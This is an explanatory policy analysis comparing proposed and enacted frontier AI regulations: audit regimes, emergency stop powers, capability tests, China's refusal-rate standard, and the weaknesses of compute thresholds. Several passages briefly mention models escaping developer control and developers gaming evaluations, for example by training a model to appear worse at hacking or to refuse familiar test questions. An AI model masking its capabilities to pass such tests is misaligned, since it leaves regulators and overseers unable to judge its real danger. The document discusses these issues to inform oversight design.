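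Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would examine the company's framework, monitoring and handling of risks, including those from internal use, and report at least every six months. It would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This goes well beyond checking compliance, because an IVO could find a framework inadequate even if the company had followed it faithfully. The standard is also vague enough that two competent IVOs could disagree about the same model, since each would have to weigh, say, faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic.

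The only licence in the bill is for the auditors. To become an IVO, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the industry and submit its proposed benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the IVO had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives an IVO a reason to report problems, even though the developer chooses and pays it. IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury.

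A developer could release a model without a favourable report. It would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it planned to respond to any recommendations, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether the plan was adequate. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. An order would go through these steps:

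1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the risk is imminent and issues a provisional order. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or 7 days after the Secretary's decision on the hearing request if that comes sooner. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days.
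4. The Secretary can renew the final order for up to 90 days at a time, each time on a new finding. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed one could go to prison for up to 10 years. Orders could apply to any frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power to stop a system is a serious one, but the government would have to make the case against the model, so poor evidence would favour release. Under a licence, the developer has to convince the authority, and poor evidence keeps the model off the market. The emergency power would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out much of the informal control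 that critics call de facto licensing, though officials might still act on other grounds.

### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's proposal, *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026), would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research and development. Anthropic would itself be subject to these rules, so it has an interest in how demanding they are. It proposes testing for four dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other three), with a public risk report every six months and regular reviews by an outside evaluator. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, as in California, whereas Illinois allows only 72 hours (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

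The June document accepts that there should ultimately be a way to block dangerous models, and offers several options. Under one, an agency could bar a developer from releasing further models if the developer had not completed its evaluations, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The bar would last until the developer had fixed the problem. This would be fairly close to a licence, because a missing or poor evaluation could be enough to delay the next release.

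Anthropic later shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress. It was still an early, private draft in November, when the law firm Baker Botts described it in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Baker Botts takes the revenue and spending thresholds from the June framework, so the bill itself may set them differently. The draft's power to block a model is much narrower than in the option above. The government could use it only against a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the risk came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

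Requiring a judge's agreement protects developers from political interference, which is one of the main objections to licensing. But the department would also need evidence of a specific danger, perhaps before the model had done anything. If testers had two days with a model and found nothing, officials might reasonably worry but would have little evidence to show a judge.

### A charter for the company

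Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, released her framework on 1 October 2026. She modeled it on the federal charters of national banks and summed it up as "you have to obtain a public charter". According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve its right to operate, while a smaller one would apply to a new National AI Charter Authority. Both would need reapproval every 10 years.

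The $1 billion threshold determines who grants the charter, but small companies also need one to exist. Each high-risk system would also need federal approval before release. Approval would depend partly on tests in isolated government facilities, where the company would have to demonstrate that the system is safe. Federal inspectors could order a company to shut a system down.

Many of the charter's conditions have little to do with whether a model is dangerous. For example, a company could not own both AI infrastructure and AI systems, and it would need a union representative on its board. The framework also does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a bank that builds its own fraud detector would need a charter, even though operating without a required charter would be illegal. Asking Congress to approve large companies individually carries a greater risk of favouritism than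 a published test would, since members could vote for or against a company for any reason.

### How the triggers compare

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Main duties | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; duties on general-purpose models since August 2025 | Over 10^25 FLOP (rebuttable), or designation by the Commission | Test, reduce risks, report incidents | Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
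| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Over 10^26 FLOP; more duties above $500 million revenue | Publish safety framework and model reports; report incidents | No veto over release; fines |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | As in California | As in California, plus registration | No veto over release; fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; filing from 2027, audits from 2028 | As in California | As in California, plus filing and annual audit | No veto over release; fines |
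| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Not enacted; rewritten in November | Over 10^26 FLOP; higher tiers at $50 million revenue and $1 billion spending, then $5 billion and $10 billion, over 36 months | Reports; then framework and audit; then IVO | Emergency orders by the Secretary of Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | June framework: over 10^25 FLOP, and either $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion research spending a year | Test, publish safety plans, hire outside evaluator | Federal judge, at the Department of Commerce's request |
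| National AI Charter | Framework, not a bill | Being an AI company; Congress decides at $1 billion or more in value | Charter; safety tests for high-risk systems | Refusal of charter or release; shutdown orders |

Small differences in wording can decide whether a company is covered. A hypothetical investor-funded start-up spends $2 billion a year on research for three years and trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP before selling anything. Under the three state laws, it is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it needs no safety framework and, in Illinois, no audit. The FRONTIER Act would treat it the same way because the Act's higher tiers require both revenue and spending. Anthropic's framework would cover it fully because either revenue or spending is enough. Jayapal's would require a charter from Congress, assuming investors value the company at more than $1 billion.

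Now suppose an established company earns $600 million a year from AI and trains its best model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act would not cover it. Anthropic's framework would, and so would the EU's rules if the company sold the model in Europe.

### Why drafters choose size and compute

One reason to select by compute is that a developer can work out before training whether a rule will apply, because it knows how many chips it has and roughly how fast they run. For example, 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and running at 40% of that speed on average, perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second in total. They will pass 10^25 operations after about two weeks and 10^26 after about 145 days. A test can't give this much notice because it requires a model to test. Revenue is less convenient than compute because the state laws look at the previous calendar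 year, so a company whose sales jump from $100 million to $2 billion in one year doesn't count as large until the next. The FRONTIER Act would check revenue each month instead.

These figures are also easy to verify, because companies already keep accounts and records of how they use their chips. An official can read these without being able to test a model for biological weapons capabilities. Drafters have closed some obvious loopholes. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act count affiliates together, which makes it harder to hide revenue in subsidiaries, and the FRONTIER Act would count development spending however the company's accountants classify it.

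The most openly political reason to select by company size or training compute is to spare small firms. Obernolte said that his bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models", in a statement quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. Jayapal's proposal is the exception, since it would require every AI company to have a charter.

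California's SB 53 is also meant to produce evidence for later laws, a purpose that suits a simple trigger. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), explains that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to address this dilemma by making companies disclose how they manage risk and letting officials verify it. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds the same approach in New York, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, including bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

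A crude trigger may be good enough for that purpose. If SB 53 covers a harmless model, its developer publishes some documents it didn't need to. A licensing law with the same trigger could keep the model off the market while officials decided whether to license it, so lawmakers would need a better reason for choosing those companies.

The drafters don't expect today's compute and revenue thresholds to last. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could exempt larger models that were harmless but couldn't cover dangerous models trained with less compute. Anthropic expects that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense. Its earlier *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* already listed performance in evaluations among the criteria for deciding which models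 to cover.

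## Schemes that decide by testing the system

Drafters who expect compute thresholds to become outdated usually want to measure capability instead. Two governments already use tests. The United States uses a classified test of hacking skill to select models for early review, but the test has no pass mark. China requires companies to show that public chatbots meet published standards, though these mostly cover what a chatbot will say rather than how dangerous its abilities are. Members of Congress and the head of Anthropic have proposed binding tests for the United States, but none had become law by early December 2026.

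### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop a test and a voluntary procedure around it. The procedure has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
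2. Officials assess the model's cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, decides whether the model crosses the threshold, after consulting other security and science officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
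4. The developer and the government choose these partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore end when the developer releases the model to partners. A developer that wants to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 March could give officials access to it from 30 January. The order sets no date for the public launch, and the public may have to wait longer.

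The order also sets no pass mark. The benchmark is a trigger criterion, because it determines which models the government should see early, and a very high score doesn't count as a failure. The order doesn't specify what a covered model must then achieve or what happens if officials dislike what they find. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capability, the order would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens.

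The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies further gaps. Major developers could decline to take part, officials could define covered models too narrowly, or the review could be too short to find the risks. The order provides no new money. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about models could also attract hackers.

Section 3(c) of the order disclaims mandatory licensing, so officials can't use that section as the basis for a licence, but they keep their powers under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls ten days later to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5, without relying on the order.

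### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that the voluntary framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. It also did not release the testing metrics, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

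Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. *Federal agencies sued* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit over the framework and criticism from Protect Democracy. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) described a coalition of left and right that wanted the White House to release the text. Large companies had already read it, but the preview had mostly excluded open-source developers. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*) and in mid-October, when Conner listed the questions it left open, including whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

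The administration's next public step was a separate arrangement. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary promise of internal controls, audits and outside evaluation. Officials and the companies met again on 3 December to agree on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027. The companies would write these standards themselves, so the accord sets no government pass mark.

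### Why critics call it de facto licensing

The argument that the framework is voluntary in name only relies mainly on the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which began before the framework was finished. On 26 June, two weeks after the export controls on Anthropic, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners. It said the government had asked it to, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. The Center for American Progress concludes that the president now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them.

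It is hard to know how freely OpenAI agreed to the 12-day delay. A company might accept one to let others repair their software, or to keep a large customer happy. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, and a request is harder to refuse after that. No published rule limited what the same officials could ask for next. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but objects to the lack of rules. In its hypothetical example, officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee.

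In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing models with advanced cyber capabilities before release is reasonable. But the GPT-5.6 episode showed that nobody had defined when the 30-day period starts, what would justify an extension or what happens when it ends. About 100 organisations had early access when she wrote in August, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

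The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned in June that voluntary schemes with wide participation tend to become expected practice. A company that stays out may look careless beside competitors that take part. Ropes & Gray also expects foreign developers to hesitate before giving an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, and their own governments may object. A voluntary NSA test could therefore miss many foreign models.

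### The civilian testing office

The order gives CAISI, the Commerce Department's office for voluntary testing, only a minor role. Officials consult its parent institute about the benchmark, but the NSA's director makes the decision.

CAISI is also very small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth that of its British counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). One director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In November, the head of the parent institute was running the center, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could let politics alter or mute the findings,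 while others think it could bring the center more influence and money.

CAISI has also stopped publishing its assessments. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly directed it to stop within days of the president signing the order. The Associated Press contrasts the office with the federal road safety agency, which crash-tests cars, shares the data and uses it to set national standards. Without published results, outside researchers cannot check whether CAISI's tests missed anything.

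A law requiring federal tests would need a much larger office or another tester. Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework would fund its testing authority with fees from the companies, according to Broadband Breakfast. The fees would make the budget less dependent on Congress, though the authority would depend on the industry it regulates for income.

### China's filing test

China requires a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration for generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Although this is legally a filing, in practice a provider waits for the regulator to accept it before launching to the public, so it works much like a licence.

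The national standard for these assessments, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It grew out of a technical document of February 2024, TC260-003, whose figures it largely carried over. The 2024 document requires a provider to build three banks of questions and test samples from them:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
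| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The general bank must cover 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialised services. People, keyword filters and classification software each check a sample of the answers. The provider must also inspect at least 4,000 items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable.

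A chatbot that refused everything would pass the refusal test on forbidden questions but fail the one on permitted questions. A provider whose model must pass both has to train it to distinguish the two kinds, at least for questions like those in the test banks.

Under these pass marks, a model can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000, or answer 15 of 300 questions it should have refused, and still pass. That may be good enough for a censor who can order corrections later, but it would be far too lax for questions about how to make a biological weapon, because one correct answer may be enough.

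The test is also a poor measure of what a model can do. A chatbot might refuse every forbidden question and still be able to break into a computer network when someone gives it the right tools. The 31 risks are mainly about content, and the pass marks don't require a provider to measure whether its model can carry out a cyberattack, help design a pathogen or escape human control. China's scheme shows that a government can publish numerical pass marks and use them to control releases, but it is weak evidence that such marks would identify the systems that worry American legislators.

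Providers can conduct the assessment themselves or hire someone else to do it, so they have opportunities to game the result. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions on average, below the required 95%, still has about a 10% chance of passing on a random sample of 300. A provider that drew three samples and reported only the best would have more than a one-in-four chance of passing. The regulator can guard against this by asking its own questions.

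### Binding tests in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would put the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that work on nuclear weapons, in charge of testing. A developer could not deploy an advanced system without joining the department's testing programme and handing over the materials it requested. The bill sets no safety criteria for systems to meet, although Nextgov's description suggested otherwise. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would receive formal risk reports, and the department would use the test data to inform standards and licensing procedures. Congress would therefore create the testing programme before the criteria for passing were settled.

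The advantage of this order is that officials would have results from real models before they wrote permanent rules. The drawback is that, until those rules existed, the bill would not stop a developer that had cooperated from deploying a system that did badly in the tests. The bill would also require the department to propose options for government control, potentially including nationalisation, if results suggested that artificial superintelligence was likely to arise.

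The bill that Senate leaders were negotiating in September would be less specific about method. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report based on two Senate aides and two other people who knew about the talks. Developers of the most capable models would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had published no text. They were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

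Who runs the tests matters because a company can influence a result without falsifying it. It could give testers a weaker version of the model, too little time or tools that don't work well. In a letter of 16 September, outside groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind ARI (2026), asked the senators for mandatory independent evaluation before models are deployed "both internally and externally". An independent tester would be of limited use if the company could choose its own pass mark. The groups also wanted the government to set the standards.

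Democrats will take control of the Senate in January 2027. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper wants robust third-party evaluation and a new committee on AI. Cruz opposes the committee but hopes for a bipartisan agreement on catastrophic risk. The September draft may therefore change a great deal before anyone introduces it.

In the House, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November. Despite the name, the scheme in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) is closer to the FRONTIER Act than to drug approval. Companies would have to maintain safety frameworks and report incidents. Outsiders would check their work, and violations would carry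 civil penalties. The government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, and states could adopt stronger rules.

The sponsors' announcement contains no numerical pass mark or fixed review period. Maloy said companies ought to be able to show they have "done their homework" before wide use, which would put at least some of the burden on developers. Under the emergency power, officials would instead have to find a danger before they could act. The sponsors were still working out details that would determine how much the law depended on tests.

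### Amodei's proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for legislation on 30 November. As Common Dreams describes it, companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block those judged unsafe. Evaluators would also work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models, but Common Dreams doesn't give their values.

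This would be much closer to licensing than the draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress. According to Baker Botts, that draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge that a model posed a near-term catastrophic risk. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with many of Amodei's proposals but pointed out that the weaker draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported. He wanted to see whether the company would back a strong one. Anthropic says it has already adopted some of the ideas, including delaying the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks.

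Amodei also suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. This would limit speed regardless of test results. If a company needed four months to build each model and used the latest one to build the next, a 90-day wait would stretch the cycle to about seven months. If AI then cut the building time to one month, the cycle would return to about four months. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed periods are too short and that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

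Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models case by case because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become. They worry that companies would continue taking the same risks with official approval. This is a good reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to abandon tests, since a test that catches some dangerous models is still useful if the government can also act on later evidence. That evidence might come too late, however, if the undetected danger could be catastrophic and irreversible. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would instead ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until Congress had passed comprehensive rules.

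### Hazard levels instead of one pass mark

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal with no named author, would sort models into hazard levels, as the government already does with nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. A laboratory is allowed to work with a very dangerous virus, but it needs much stronger containment than one that studies a harmless bacterium.

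Several agencies would set the levels together, including the federal standards institute, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Officials would check them against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies, with full access to models and facilities, to test whether each model's safeguards matched its level.

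A simple capability test that refused every model able to attack a hospital's computers would block useful models, because the same skill helps the hospital find its own weaknesses. Under the hazard framework, a capability test would instead set the level, and a safeguard test would show whether the developer had done enough. The safeguard test would be harder for open weights, because users can remove many of the safeguards.

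The framework is vague about enforcement. It mentions civil liability and penalties for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks or recklessly ignore warning signs, but it does not expressly give examiners the power to refuse a release. A law based on the framework would have to specify who decides if a company and its examiners disagreed about whether a model was ready.

### How the testing schemes compare

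| Scheme | Who tests | What they examine | Pass mark | Time | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA-led group of agencies | Cyber capability | None; a secret threshold decides coverage | Access up to 30 days before release to partners | Nobody under the order itself |
| China's filing test | Provider or hired assessor; regulator reviews | Answers, refusals and training data | 90% acceptable; 95% and 5% refusal marks | The standard fixes no review period | Cyberspace Administration |
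| Risk Evaluation Act | Department of Energy | Risks of advanced systems, including superintelligence | None yet; test data to inform later standards | No period reported | Nobody on the basis of test results; developers must take part before deployment |
| Senate draft | In dispute | Catastrophic risk | Unsettled | Unsettled | Federal government, subject to court challenge |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Outside reviewers | Companies' safety work | None announced | None announced | Federal government, in an emergency |
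| Amodei's proposals | Independent testers and embedded evaluators | Risks before training, internal use and release | Safety thresholds, without reported values | Possible 60 to 90 days before use in building a successor | Federal government |
| Hazard-level framework | Embedded federal examiners | Three kinds of danger, and the safeguards against them | Safeguards required at each level | Six months to publish the levels; no review period | No express power of refusal |

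### A public pass mark or a secret one

De Mooy proposes that the government publish its thresholds for AI but keep its tests secret. Export-control rules have long published figures such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies could work out their obligations, while the government's assessment methods stayed classified.

The comparison is limited because an engineer can read the length of a key from a product's design, but someone has to test a model to find out how well it hacks. De Mooy wants developers to be able to predict, before training ends, whether the government will review a model. A published capability threshold would help them plan, but they could not be certain until they had a model to measure. She proposes a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by more detailed tests.

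Ropes & Gray notes that under the order developers may not know in advance whether a model is covered. They also had no chance to comment on the criteria, as they normally would when a federal agency sets a standard. This uncertainty is harder on small companies, which may not be able to keep paying staff and renting chips while they wait for an answer. Large developers have teams in Washington and, if Stan's report is right, have already read the framework. Keeping the framework from everyone else does little to stop gaming by the companies most able to do it, though they may not have seen the classified threshold.

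A public capability threshold gives developers a target, but aiming for it isn't always harmful. If a company makes its model worse at hacking to stay below the threshold, the model really is less dangerous. This is an advantage over a compute threshold, which a company can stay under while building an equally dangerous model more efficiently. Aiming for a capability threshold is harmful when the model only appears worse, for instance because the developer has trained it to fail the test or to refuse familiar questions. Keeping the questions secret and changing them protects against this better than keeping the threshold secret.

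Officials still have reasons to hide some details of a threshold. If they published exactly which attacks they can test for, a hostile state might learn what they cannot detect. But a general standard, such as being able to break into a well-defended network without human help, would reveal much less and still let developers know what the government cares about.

Secrecy is hardest to defend once officials have made a decision, because a developer that doesn't know why the government held back its model cannot fix the problem or argue that there isn't one. De Mooy would require the government to give written reasons, with narrow exceptions for national security, and to allow an appeal to another authority. If the maximum period ran out, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it.

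She would also have the government publish how many models it reviewed each year, how long the reviews took and how they ended. These figures would not reveal any test questions but, together with later incident reports, would let outsiders begin to check how many dangerous models had passed and how many apparently safe ones had been delayed.

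## How well company size and compute track dangerous capability

A test can catch a dangerous model only if someone submits it. Most of the laws passed so far use training compute and company revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties, so it matters how often these measures identify the models with dangerous abilities. In 2024 researchers had little data to settle this. They now have compute estimates for many well-known models, and several groups have measured how soon freely downloadable models match the leading models at hacking.

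### The dispute of 2024

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that fixed compute thresholds would probably fail because the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion weights, did worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. Aya 23 8B easily beat BLOOM, which has 22 times as many weights. Hooker attributed such gains to cleaner data and better training methods. She added that no government had explained why it set its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and that no model then in use exceeded the American threshold of 10^26.

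Her examples are weaker than they look because they measure models by their number of weights, while the laws use the number of training operations. That number also depends on how much data the developer uses, so a small model trained on a lot of text can take as much compute as a large one trained on little.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, replied that Hooker had paid too little attention to what the thresholds were for. They agreed that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. But compute is easy to check in advance, and cutting it usually makes the model worse, which discourages developers from evading a threshold that way. They would use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine further, and use evaluations to determine what safeguards a model needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise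 rejects compute as a basis for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

The two sides were closer than this exchange suggests. Hooker wanted thresholds that adjust automatically to the models released each year, along with an index of several performance measures. Heim and Koessler also expected regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. The two sides disagreed more about how quickly compute would become less useful as a proxy. Heim and Koessler thought this might happen gradually.

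### Compute and capability since then

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, yet it did better at many useful tasks, such as coding. *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, explains how. Developers first pre-train a model on enormous amounts of text, then post-train it to improve how it answers and solves problems. Pre-training used to take about 100 times as much compute as post-training. From around September 2024, new methods for teaching models to reason made post-training much more productive. In Epoch's illustration, spending $2 million on post-training with these methods lets a developer cut pre-training from $200 million to $20 million without losing performance.

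The tenfold saving is a rough estimate that varies between benchmarks, but a change of that size is hard to call gradual. Epoch AI expected the effect to be temporary, because it thought developers could not keep expanding post-training so quickly for much more than a year, and predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute again. It also estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A trigger based on spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, would therefore have captured OpenAI's growing effort, while one based on the compute used for its flagship model would not. However, this evidence covers only one company, and the spending figures are projections.

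Epoch AI also publishes compute estimates alongside scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In 2023 more compute went with much better performance. GPT-4 used about 26 times as much as Llama 2-70B and scored 126 against 113. Some later models look very different:

| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Index score (uncertainty range) |
|---|---|---|---|
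| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147 (144–154) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150 (146–158) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 (likely) | 146 (143–152) |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 (likely) | 148 (145–155) |

Grok 4 apparently took 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, yet their scores on the index are almost the same. The European and American compute thresholds both lie between the two models. Even if the estimate for Grok 4 is several times too high, the difference in compute is still very large. But the index measures general ability, and a model with a high score may not be good at hacking or biology.

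Outsiders can't compare compute with dangerous capability for the leading models of 2026, because Epoch AI gives no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Muse Spark. A regulator could demand the figures from the developers, but the public can't check whether a compute threshold covers these models.

Training compute also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study that rated hacking tasks by how long they take human experts. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at half of the tasks that take about 3.1 hours. When the researchers re-ran its failures with a budget of 10 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Some of that gain may come from a second attempt, but the model's training compute did not change. According to *Import AI 452*, the study included a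 new set of 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates.

A regulator could also count the compute used to run a model toward the threshold, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that coverage would then depend on how people use the model, which a developer couldn't know before training. Extra running compute also helps only up to a point. A GPT-4-level model probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal amount without much more research.

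### How a fixed threshold ages

Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 / log r years. At 3-fold a year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after about 2.1 years. At 16-fold a year, the same tenfold drop would take about 10 months, and after two years the capability would need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, close to what Epoch estimates OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

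The data are consistent with either rate. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, scored higher than the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index with less than a sixth of the compute, which implies that the compute needed for a given score fell about 2.8-fold a year. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored higher with an eighth of the compute, which implies a fall of about 15-fold a year.

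Neither calculation isolates progress in methods, because DeepSeek may have been more efficient than its competitors at the time. The scores are also uncertain. Comparing GPT-5 with Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later, would imply a fall of more than 100-fold a year, which is not a credible trend. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, can produce comparable models with much less compute, possibly below every threshold. Much of the new model's capability then comes from compute used to train the stronger model, which isn't counted in the new model's total.

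Capable models are becoming cheaper to train, but developers keep increasing the compute used to train their largest ones, so a fixed compute threshold covers more models each year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26 in April 2025. To forecast later counts, they assumed that total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would divide it among large and small models roughly as they did from 2017 to 2023.

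| Threshold | Models in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The figures come from a database of notable models that leaves out many smaller ones, so the true numbers could be higher. A licensing office that could handle two applications in 2025 might need to handle dozens a year by 2028, many of them for models well behind the leading ones.

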